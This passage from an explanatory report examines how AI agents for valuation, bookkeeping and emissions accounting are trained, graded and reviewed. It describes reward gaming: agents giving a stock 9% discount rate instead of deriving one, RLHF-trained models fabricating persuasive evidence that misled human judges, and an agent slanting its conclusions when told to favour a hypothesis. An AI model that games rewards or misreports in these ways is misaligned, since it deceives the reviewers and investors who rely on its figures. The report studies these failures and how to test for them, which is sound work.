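| Derivations that succeed | Average reward for deriving | Reward for always answering 9%, with no checks | Share to check if a stock paragraph loses 4 points | Share to check if it loses all 10 |
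|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 10 | Over 75% | Over 30% |
| 75% | 8.5 | 10 | Over 37.5% | Over 15% |
| 90% | 9.4 | 10 | Over 15% | Over 6% |

The shortcut has the greatest advantage early in training, when the agent makes the most mistakes. The agent may therefore almost stop trying to derive rates before it can learn to do so reliably. Occasional checks with a heavy penalty can prevent this, but the table is based on a checker that recognises every stock paragraph and never penalises a genuine paragraph.

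Fine-tuning, which here means training a model to reproduce a set of example answers, has a similar weakness. An industry's usual rates and the standard phrases of an investment memo recur in hundreds of examples, while the reason for giving one company a rate of 10.5% may appear only once.

### When the grader can't see the evidence

The best-known early demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It trained small models on two tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's ratings or an automatic substitute for them. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write computer programs.

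People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong work that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
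| Questions, with a reward built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

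A later attempt to repeat part of the study casts doubt on how far it applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which supplied the scores, never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

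Chandna and colleagues retrained a newer model with the full passage available to both the model and the grader. Its accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they hid the passage from the grader again and cut it short for the model, the newer model did little better than guessing after training, though its accuracy didn't fall as the older model's had in the original set-up. Some of the original effect may therefore be due to the older model or how the researchers prompted it. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't rerun the human study.

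The original researchers defend their design in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say they withheld the passage because people with little time can't check long articles either, and that popular training software commonly cuts text short. Their reasoning fairly describes a hurried reviewer, but the design makes the study weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

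The disputed design is relevant to accounting because an AI judge that reads a valuation memo without seeing the accounts is in much the same position as the reward model that couldn't see the passage. Both sets of experiments suggest that training improves accuracy when the reward depends on the evidence, but has little effect on accuracy when the reward depends only on the argument.

### Training an agent on valuations

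Lu and colleagues, who built the valuation benchmark GAUGE, tried to teach agents better judgement in two ways. They first added information to the agents' instructions. Tables of typical industry assumptions, with no figures from the company under test, raised the valuation judgement score by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.7) and left the mechanical scores unchanged. Worked examples raised the judgement score by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

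They then fine-tuned a model on 146 complete runs by another agent and compared its work before and after on 15 tasks.

| Part of the score | Change after fine-tuning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | +8.4 | +1.8 to +14.9 |
| Assumptions | −4.9 | −8.9 to −0.6 |
| Overall | −0.8 | −3.6 to +2.0 |

In both experiments, the agent improved mostly on the items that GAUGE scores by ranges. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned from the data where professionals' numbers fall, "not the judgment that surrounds them". This conclusion fits the invented reward table, since an agent that has seen the industry's range can enter a rate inside it without learning anything about the company.

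The fine-tuning experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two runs for each of 150 companies, and the researchers used scores on the code checks to choose which runs to keep. They therefore selected for sound spreadsheets, regardless of the quality of the judgement in them. The agent that produced the runs also failed about a third of GAUGE's judgement criteria. The experiment, which Lu and colleagues call exploratory, shows that copying well-built workbooks doesn't teach judgement. Training on examples that senior analysts had chosen for their reasoning might work better.

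### Training on a rubric

Rubric-based training adds up an AI judge's marks on each criterion and uses the total as the reward. This suits work without a single right answer, but the agent learns whatever the judge tends to reward. In the invented test of memos, polish added 12 to 14 points, while a planted error lowered the score by only 8 to 10. An agent trained on those scores would gain more from better prose than from reading the units correctly.

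A more specific rubric can reduce the problem. An agent can meet the criterion "Justifies the discount rate" with a stock paragraph. To meet "States the largest customer's share of revenue and how it affects the rate", it must at least find a figure in the accounts, which a program can check. The agent could still quote the share and then use 9% regardless.

There is little direct evidence on what rubric-based training does to accounting agents. GAUGE used code checks to select its fine-tuning examples, and the closest experiment in auditing used a monetary reward. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generate a year of records for a fictitious Brazilian company and plant defects in them. An agent's score is the fines it risks by missing defects, plus 250 reais for each false alarm. How well the agent writes does not affect the score.

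A small model still didn't learn to audit. After fine-tuning on verified examples, it produced perfectly formatted work but identified no defects itself. After reinforcement learning, it again found none in any of the 30 test cases. Theodoro and Theodoro treat these results as diagnostic, and a larger model might have done better. But the results show that a sound reward isn't enough. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so a model that never reports a defect is never rewarded for finding one.

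### Good answers with poor evidence

A model that has learned the look of expertise better than the substance would probably give well-written answers with unreliable references. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when it tested models on real questions that people had put to a climate chatbot. Climate scientists helped write a separate rubric for each question. The strongest models often showed what the researchers call PhD-level understanding, and their answers beat those that specialists had written with help from a weaker model. Yet 10–25% of the models' references were hallucinated, as were 50–80% of their images in some settings.

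When specialists compared five kinds of answer, they rated OpenAI's o3 highest for knowledge, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, and lowest for citations. A developer who trained on the knowledge ratings alone would have rewarded the model with the lowest-rated citations.

The test conditions partly explain the invented references. The models had no search tool, but their instructions required a web address for every piece of evidence, so they had to recall addresses. An agent that can open its sources should do much better, and newer models have replaced all of those tested. The judge in *CLINB* checked whether each link was valid, and a training reward could include the same check. It would catch an invented page, but not a real page that fails to support the claim. Up to half of the sources were inaccessible, for example behind a paywall.

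The specialists rated Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5, but the more senior climate scientists who re-examined 72 disputed comparisons leaned towards GPT-5. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the specialists had grown used to Gemini's style while preparing the data. If they are right, training on the specialists' ratings would have taught a model to write like Gemini, though 72 comparisons are too few to be sure.

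Models also cite the wrong evidence for correct bookkeeping entries. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements and asked for a balance sheet and journal entries, with supporting documents cited for each entry. The benchmark fixes the accounting policies in advance, so every question has one answer. In the records the researchers analysed most closely, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points.

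An auditor who traced such an entry would find the wrong invoice even though the figure was correct. Similarly, models in *PCFBench* estimated a product's total emissions better than they performed the steps behind it. The six models in *FinBalance* were mostly small or no longer new when tested in June 2026, so the best current models probably make fewer of these errors.

### A year of bookkeeping

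The harm from shortcuts can build up over a long task. In 2025, the research company Penrose had several models keep a real software company's books for a year and compared the results with an accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before establishing what the source data meant, then had difficulty correcting the entries.

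Lee (2025), in *AI In Accounting*, adds that the models tended to fall back on cash accounting, which records income when the money arrives. If a customer pays 12,000 dollars in January for a year's subscription, the company should recognise 1,000 dollars of revenue each month and show the rest as a service it still owes. A model that records all 12,000 dollars as January revenue overstates that month's revenue by 11,000 dollars and leaves out what the company still owes the customer. The bank balance is still correct, so comparing the books with the bank statement won't reveal the mistake.

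Newer tests show better results but the same weakness. ERP News reports over 90% accuracy on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, with a significant drop on the month-end close. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), the best model still fails about one task in six. Claude Opus 5's perfect score on simplified closing tasks suggests that the strongest models have since largely overcome this weakness on short, well-defined cases. That score doesn't show whether a small error in January would still distort the books in December.

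### Trainees imitate too

People also learn professional judgement partly by copying. A junior analyst starts from last year's file, picks up the usual discount rates, and repeats phrases from a senior colleague's memo before understanding them. On this view, an agent that has learned which figures professionals tend to choose is at an early stage of learning judgement in the same way.

GAUGE's human results give this some support. The gap between construction and judgement was 3.6 points for senior analysts and 26.7 for juniors, whose gap was about the same as the median agent's. Newer models also tend to pass more of the judgement criteria. Moonshot's Kimi k2.6 passed 44% and its later k2.7-code passed 59%, though the newer k3 passed 54%.

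There is also a sound statistical reason to stay near the typical answer. A company's accounts are noisy evidence of its risk, so a sensible analyst combines them with what she knows about the industry:

estimate = w × (rate suggested by the company's evidence) + (1 − w) × (industry average)

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the evidence. If the estimate from the accounts is 12%, the industry average is 9%, and the evidence justifies a weight of one half, the best estimate is 10.5%. Answering 12% would be less typical but also less accurate. So answers close to the average don't prove that an agent lacks judgement. It would be damning if the agent gave the average however strong the evidence was, which would mean a weight of zero.

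Agents are less like trainees in how they improve. A supervisor who has read the accounts can ask a junior why she chose 9%, and have her redo the work if the reason is unsound. An agent trained on a score isn't questioned this way unless the grader can check its reason. Rising judgement scores don't establish that agents are learning judgement, because an AI judge awards most of them, and newer models may also be better at writing what a judge likes. To tell judgement from the appearance of it, someone has to test whether an agent's answers depend on the facts.

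### Changing one fact

The most direct test of judgement is to change one decisive fact in a company's file, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system's answer changes. The test doesn't need a reference answer, because experts who would choose different discount rates can usually agree on whether the new fact should raise or lower the rate.

Suppose that one customer provides 60% of a company's revenue. A tester makes a second version of the file in which no customer provides more than 1%, and a third that restores the large customer but changes the company's name. Three invented agents value each version ten times and give these average rates:

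| Version of the file | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer provides 60% of revenue | 10.4% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| No customer provides more than 1% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| One large customer, new company name | 10.4% | 9.1% | 9.0% |

Agent A's rate changes with the customers but not with the company's name, as it should. Agent B gives the typical rate whatever the file contains. Agent C looks well informed on the original file, but its rate depends on the name, so it is probably recalling something about the company from its training data. All three might write the same persuasive paragraph about the original file.

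Agent A could still be following a crude rule, such as adding 1.4 points for any large customer. To check this, the tester can change the large customer to a government that has signed a 20-year contract with guaranteed payments. Most analysts would then worry much less about the concentration, and an agent that still answered 10.4% would need a good explanation.

The same test works for carbon footprints. In the invented winery, a practitioner who subtracts a credit because the grape residue replaces animal feed gets 1.13 kg CO2e per kilogram of wine. If the farmers stop taking the residue and the winery has to dump it, the credit has no basis and the footprint should rise to at least 1.25 kg, so an agent that still subtracts the credit is filling in a template.

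These edits have to be consistent, because if the tester changes the customer's share in one table but not in the notes, the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the fact. To avoid this, Theodoro and Theodoro recalculate nearly all of the later documents after they plant a defect. They also found that agents in their first study could open a file describing the kinds of defect, and had read it in most of the runs they checked. They now treat those results as exploratory.

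### Unusual companies and planted errors

Typical answers fail on untypical companies, so a test should include plenty of them. A tester can measure how much better an agent does than a program that always gives the industry median:

skill = 1 − (agent's average distance from the experts' midpoint) / (median's average distance from it)

Suppose several experts put one company's rate between 12% and 14%, with a midpoint of 13%, while the industry median is 9%. An agent that answers 12% is 1 point from the midpoint and the median is 4 points from it, so the agent's skill is 0.75. An agent that answers 9.2% scores 0.05. On an ordinary company, where the experts' midpoint might be 9.1%, the two agents would be hard to tell apart. Experts may disagree more about unusual companies, so the tester needs several experts and should ignore small differences in skill.

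Another kind of unusual case presents familiar facts in unfamiliar words. Theodoro and Theodoro reworded the signs of some defects after finalising the keyword lists of a rules program. A general-purpose agent found all 15 defects with a new date format, all of which the program missed. When the rewording changed the vocabulary and not just the format, the agent found only 20 of 45. These results are also exploratory, because a safeguard on the scoring failed, but they suggest that the agent handled new formats much better than new vocabulary.

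Planting errors in the evidence tests whether an agent notices that the documents can't all be true. *FinBalance* has 230 such cases. For each, the researchers built a consistent set of records, then introduced a contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total or an invalid tax exemption certificate. The correct response is to identify the problem and not produce a balance sheet.

Tumpati and colleagues also tried giving the models feedback. A program recalculated the balance sheet from each model's own entries, showed the model any differences, and let it revise its answer once. The feedback concerned only whether the model's figures agreed with one another. In three families of models, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models became worse, by 13 to 52 points, at identifying the planted contradictions that made documents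 impossible to reconcile. The experiment involved no training, but a training reward for balanced books could easily have the same effect.

Developers could also reward agents for responding correctly to changed facts and planted errors. In the discount-rate example, they could reward an agent for moving the rate in the right direction between two versions of a file. An agent that always answers 9% would not earn this reward. But an agent might learn only the particular edits used in training, so testers would need to keep some kinds of change for the final test.

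## Is one consistent answer better than many differing ones?

An agent that responds well to the facts still has to choose whether to split the winery's emissions by mass or by value. Accountants would differ on this choice, but many copies of one agent would mostly make the same one. That consistency helps readers compare companies but can mislead those who want to add up the companies' emissions.

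### What consistency is worth

The international sustainability standard IFRS S1 was a response to calls from investors and lenders for more consistent, comparable and verifiable information, according to ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1*. Investors and lenders still lack consistent information. The data company MSCI holds nearly 98,000 annual emissions disclosures from listed companies, and its *The Promise and Limitations of AI in Climate Data* (2026) reports that about 36% of Scope 1 and 2 disclosures don't state whether they cover the whole company. MSCI lists more than 200 types of judgement call it makes to produce comparable data from such figures. It sells that data, so it has some interest in presenting the work as difficult.

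Comparing results across years also requires a consistent method. If the winery splits emissions by mass one year and by value the next, its reported footprint rises 24%, from 1.00 to 1.24 kg CO2e per kilogram of wine, even though its actual emissions have not changed. An auditor who wants to repeat the calculation also needs a system that gives the same answer twice, which the repeatability score measures.

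### A shared benchmark for ratings

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies*, want to use AI to harmonise the diverging scores that rating agencies give the same company. They propose that people and AI build a benchmark dataset for each company:

1. Language models collect metrics from international, national, local and industry standards, add some from the company's own report, and remove duplicates.
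2. Three AI agents separately fill in and evaluate every metric, and the researchers average the results.
3. A human expert goes through all the metrics, and the expert's answers become the reference.
4. A formula called STRIDE scores how far users can trust the dataset.
5. A procedure called SR-Delta applies an agency's published rating method to the dataset and compares the result with the agency's own rating.

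Cai and colleagues tried this on one company, the electronics manufacturer Luxshare, with 527 metrics and one expert. They reason that any difference in step 5 must come from the data, because the rating method is the same on both sides.

Their main example doesn't fit that reasoning. MSCI had deducted 1.2 points under a rule about companies that fail to disclose "specific pay totals" for top executives. The dataset recorded that Luxshare had disclosed a total, so the deduction seemed wrong. But MSCI, in explaining the rule, also asks for each person's salary, pension and other components. Cai and colleagues accept that both readings are plausible and suggest that MSCI clarify the rule. The comparison was useful for finding an ambiguous rule, but the disagreement was over the rule's meaning, not the data. The dataset also came from a report on the whole of 2024. MSCI could not have read that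 report for its rating, which ran from November 2023 to May 2024.

The trust score needs more work as well. With the equal weights used for Luxshare, it is:

trust = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (credibility + reliability + intimacy − self-serving purpose) / 4

"Intimacy" here means how closely people and AI work together. Luxshare's values for the parts of the formula were 0.82, 0.83, 0.32 and 1, which give a score of 0.56. If each part runs from 0 to 1, the score can only fall between 0.44 and 0.68, so 0.56 is about the middle of the scale. The formula also counts separation of roles, such as having different people build and check the dataset, as self-serving purpose. Luxshare's dataset had full separation, which lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.56. Disagreement between the expert and the agents raises the score. These look like mistakes that a later version could fix. Cai and colleagues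 say nobody has tested the framework at scale.

The repairs would not solve a harder problem. If agencies adjusted their ratings towards this dataset, they would converge on one expert's reading of 527 metrics, with all the weaknesses of a single-author answer key.

### Different suppliers, different answers

Using AI doesn't produce consistency unless everyone uses the same AI. For *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave models from seven suppliers the same 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls and the same instructions for scoring them on qualities such as sentiment and climate risk. The models' rankings of the calls correlated at only 0.52 on average. Agreement was high for sentiment (0.85) and lowest (0.23) for a measure with an explicit rule, which was to count specific details, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words.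 Evidently, a precise rule doesn't guarantee that models apply it the same way, although a short program would do the division more reliably. The researchers used cheap models from late 2025 without tools, and found that newer ones disagreed less but still substantially.

Averaging the seven models' results made the rankings reliable for ten of the thirteen measures, but the absolute levels reliable for only five. *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern among four models that scored Japanese companies. The models agreed more on the order of the companies than on their scores. Reliable rankings could be enough for an investor picking the best tenth of companies, but a regulator applying a fixed threshold needs the scores themselves to be reliable.

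The choice of AI supplier can even determine whether a result shows a rise or a fall. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 of Anthropic's Claude agents work out how trading volume in a large US share fund had changed over ten years. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both measures are defensible. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 OpenAI agents given the same task.

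Gao and Xiao then showed the Claude agents the five top-rated reports. Among agents using the same kind of measure, the spread of answers often fell by 80–99%, but not because the agents had worked out which measure was better. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The agents' answers had become more alike without necessarily becoming more accurate, as with the staff auditors who agreed more the longer they worked for the same superior.

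### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 companies of similar size each estimate their emissions, and that each estimate is typically wrong by 30%, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out in the average:

typical error of the average = 30% / √50 ≈ 4%

Now suppose all 50 companies use one system whose figures are always 10% too low. Each company's figure is much more accurate than before, but the average is also 10% too low, and it would still be 10% too low if 5,000 companies reported.

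| Arrangement | Typical error for one company | Typical error of the average of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | 30% | 4% |
| One system, always 10% too low | 10% | 10% |
| Five systems, each about 10% off, with unrelated errors | 10% | 4.5% |

With more than nine companies, the independent estimates give the better average. A government adding up national emissions, or a bank adding up its borrowers' emissions, should therefore worry about a shared system even if it is the most accurate available. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the general argument to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture", in which institutions that share a model also share its mistakes.

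The shared system is much better for comparing two companies, provided its percentage error is the same for both. If they emit 100 and 110 tonnes, independent errors of 30% will put them in the wrong order about 41% of the time. A shared system that is 10% too low will report 90 and 99, which is the right order, every time. But suppose the system is 20% too low on plastic and correct on glass. A company that emits 100 tonnes from plastic bottles will report 80, and a rival that emits 90 tonnes from glass will report 90. Every buyer who compares them will choose the higher emitter, and the figures will look reassuringly stable from year to year.

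An error shared by every report is easier to correct, since one fix repairs them all, but harder to find, because nobody sees a differing figure that would prompt a question. This is a good reason to use several systems, provided their errors are unrelated. Agreement between the systems doesn't show whether their errors are related. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models can agree more often than chance simply because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

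### When software decides what "material" means

A shared system also makes choices where no answer is wrong. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the title phrase for cases where a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. They don't object to every such choice, since a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. Their examples come mostly from law, hiring and content moderation. The closest to accounting is a US tax assistant that requires a yes or no answer to whether an expense was "necessary".

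"Material" is ambiguous because the EU and the ISSB define it differently. It is also vague because, even after a company has settled on one definition, somebody must decide whether a particular matter is important enough to report. Telling the agent which standard applies removes the ambiguity but not the vagueness.

Several of the risks in their taxonomy would apply to an agent that drafts materiality assessments. Take the mining company that left its new copper mine out of its report:

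- *Normative smuggling* means that the model substitutes its own values and presents the result as neutral. An agent might treat a small share of revenue as decisive and write that the mine "is not material", as if this were a measurement.
- *Loss of residuals* means that a borderline case disappears into a category. The reviewer sees a list of material topics, and nothing on it shows that the mine was a close call.
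- *Displacement of interpretive authority* means that the power to decide moves from people who must justify themselves to the designers of the model. Here it would move from the managers and the assurance practitioner to a software company that has never heard of the mine.
- *Interpretive lock-in* means that the first reading becomes the default. Next year's agent starts from this year's list.
- *Monoculture* means that the same thing happens everywhere, so no other mining company's report includes a similar mine that might make a reader wonder.

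Survey evidence suggests that models share a view of materiality. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) asked ten models questions from a survey of fund managers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models rated the financial materiality of environmental and social issues at 2.84 on average, against the managers' 2.29, and they differed from one another much less than people do. For greenhouse gas emissions, the figures were 3.41 and 2.50. The models may be right about the finance, but the ISSB's definition of materiality depends on what could influence investors' decisions, so investors' own views are relevant evidence. An agent that rates these issues higher than investors do might include topics that they would ignore. Newer models may answer differently.

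People also settle open terms by habit, and an assurance leader must personally review significant judgements. That safeguard works only if she can see that a person or an agent made a judgement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation technique that would help, in which software judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to a person if the verdicts differ. An agent that judged the copper mine to be material under two of five wordings would at least have identified it as a close call.

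### Who should settle a contested choice?

Standard-setters have the best claim to settle choices that affect comparisons between companies, because they consult in public and their rules bind competitors equally. But they are slow and sometimes can't agree. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol began revising its rules on purchased electricity in 2022. Its proposed hour-by-hour rule for renewable certificates drew low support in a consultation with nearly 1,100 responses, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Some respondents thought the emissions figure should reflect what a company buys, while others thought it should reflect when and where the company uses power. In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on multiple approaches that reflect these aims. The final standard, now a joint project with the International Organization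 for Standardization, is due in late 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

Companies know their own circumstances, and that knowledge matters most for judging materiality. The Australian text of IFRS S1, in AASB's *Qualitative characteristics of useful sustainability-related financial information*, calls materiality "entity-specific" and warns that comparability is not uniformity, because making different things look alike doesn't help readers. But companies also benefit from a flattering answer, so they need a practitioner to challenge them.

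Software suppliers have the weakest claim to make these choices. They don't hold consultations, aren't accountable to the report's readers, and can change a default overnight. Yet they will make most of the choices in practice, because an agent that matches 10,000 purchases can't stop to ask about each one. A reasonable rule would be for the agent to calculate how much each choice changes the total, use a documented default where the effect is small, and ask the company where it is large. Where the standard-setter has already decided, the agent should follow the standard.

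### What to tell the reader

Whoever makes the choice, the company still has to decide how much of it to show. Suppose a second invented winery has a footprint 10% higher than the first under every method:

| Method | First winery | Second winery |
|---|---|---|
| Split by mass | 1.00 kg | 1.10 kg |
| Credit for replaced feed | 1.13 kg | 1.24 kg |
| Split by value | 1.24 kg | 1.36 kg |
| Residue treated as waste | 1.25 kg | 1.38 kg |

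If the first winery publishes only 1.24 and the second only 1.10, a buyer will pick the wrong wine.

Disclosing the method adds one line for the reader. The buyer then knows that the two figures aren't comparable, but can't convert one into the other without the wineries' prices and weights. Companies often omit even this disclosure. MSCI found that for 47% of reported Scope 2 figures, companies don't state whether they used the grid average or their own contracts.

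A range is nearly as short as a single figure, and the AASB text accepts that a range of possible amounts can be verifiable. But as in grading, a range suits a missing meter reading better than a choice of method. The wineries would report 1.00–1.25 and 1.10–1.38. Because the ranges overlap, a buyer would conclude that nobody can tell which wine is better, although the first is lower on every row. The reader also has to work out whether a range reflects poor data or a choice between methods.

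Showing the result under several permitted methods lets the buyer compare like with like. EU rules already require companies to report two figures for electricity, while IFRS standards require only the one based on the grid average, according to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*. But the number of figures grows quickly. Four ways to treat the residue, two for electricity and two for filling gaps make 16 footprints for one wine, and few buyers would read them all. Some people also fear that extra figures will distract from the main one. In an open letter, CATF (2026), an environmental group, supports separate reporting of other climate actions but insists that it should never make the inventory less accurate.

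Producing the alternatives is now cheap. Gao and Xiao built a second system in which one agent lists the choices behind a published study, another rejects the invalid ones, and a third runs the rest. It cost a median of $56 and took about three hours of agent time per study. The system also shows which choices affect the conclusion. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the valid analyses that used the original definition of the outcome, but in 2% of those that used a different definition. A company could run all 16 footprints the same way, publish only the one or two alternatives that noticeably change the result, and keep the rest on file for the auditor.

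An agent should choose its headline method before it sees the figures. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents analysing one social science question used methods at least as varied as those of human teams. But when Claude Code was told to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. An agent that has 16 footprints for a wine and is told to present it favourably could do much the same without altering any of the numbers.

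## Do human reviewers catch plausible errors?

A flattering write-up of unchanged figures does little harm if somebody reads it critically. Nearly every plan for using agents in accounting relies on such a reader at some point, and the FRC includes human review among its safeguards. How well human review works depends on how much of the output people look at and how many errors they recognise in that part.

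### Flags and samples

Watershed gives the example of a company that buys 40,000 different materials. Checking every match at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of one person's work. Companies buy agents to avoid this work, so reviewers either look only at what the system flags or check a random sample.

In Watershed's matching system, one agent proposes an emission factor and a second agent scores the match without seeing the first agent's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't raise the score. The system flags weak matches for a person to review. Watershed reports an error rate of 0.3% among the matches that the second agent rated high quality.

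If the second agent gave that rating to 30,000 of the 40,000 matches, about 90 would be wrong, and nobody would review them. These would be the most plausible errors, because they would already have passed one check. The other 10,000 matches would still take a person nearly 1,700 hours to review. The 0.3% error rate is a vendor's own figure and probably rests on very few errors. If it comes from Watershed's test set of 1,039 items, it represents at most three wrong matches, and the true rate could be two or three times as high.

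A random sample covers the confident matches too. For an error rate e, a sample of n items and a reviewer who recognises a share r of the errors she sees:

chance of catching at least one error = 1 − (1 − e × r)^n

With 1% of items wrong, a sample of 300 contains at least one error 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). If a reviewer recognises only 30% of the errors she sees, her chance of catching at least one falls to about 59% (1 − 0.997^300). To get back to 95%, she would have to check about 1,000 items, which at 10 minutes each takes 166 hours instead of 50.

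The reviewer will also underestimate the error rate. Her 300 items contain three errors on average, a rate of 1%, but she recognises only about one, so she will report roughly 0.3%. The full set has 400 wrong matches, and nearly all will stay in the accounts unless she works out what caused the one she found and searches for others like it.

### Checking greenhouse gas figures

A recognition rate of 30% is close to what Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* for one type of error. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure for one emissions scope and one year, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of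 which had a wrong suggestion.

The last two columns below apply the sampling formula to the results, on the assumption that 1% of items contain that type of error.

| Type of error | Share that people caught | Chance of catching at least one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digits | 82% | 92% | 364 |
| Figure for the wrong year or scope | about 77% | 90% | 388 |
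| Figure that breaks a definition in the instructions | 31% | 61% | 965 |

People were good at comparing a number with a table but poor at deciding whether it was the right kind of number. They also made the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct suggestion. Recognizing that it was correct required knowing the difference between Scope 2 figures based on the local grid and those based on a company's contracts, and only 21% handled it correctly.

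Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus of 75 pence for being among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was so small or because people were already trying. An auditor who could lose her licence has a much stronger incentive, but incentives don't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical participants caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same as that of other participants.

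The participants were members of the public who had taken a short tutorial, so qualified accountants would presumably do better on the definitions. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) from not understanding the task. The distinction hardly matters for a company that gives this kind of checking to temporary staff.

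### When professionals see a wrong answer

Medicine has better evidence on how experts respond to wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

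Some of this may be ordinary deference to a colleague. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. A confident junior may therefore mislead a reviewer just as easily, but an AI agent can produce 40,000 matches in an afternoon, far more than a junior could.

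Experts are less likely to accept an AI's errors when they have already formed a view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before they saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to change their minds about whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% understates how easily the AI swayed them, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the expert started out wrong or the AI was right.

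Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something outside their normal job. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their real work, though the mammogram results are a clear exception.

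Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be with a good agent. At Watershed's 0.3% error rate, a reviewer would see one error in every 333 matches, or about one every 55 hours at ten minutes a match. People who are told to look for something that rare may well stop looking carefully, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

### Evidence from auditors

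There are fewer studies of auditors, and they show mistakes in both directions. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less sceptical when they used data tests inherited from someone else than when they developed the tests themselves. Explaining how the inherited tests were built made auditors substantially more sceptical, but still less so than if they had developed the tests. People who use an agent certified by a central team inherit its tests in the same way, so the team should at least explain how the agent works and where it failed in testing.

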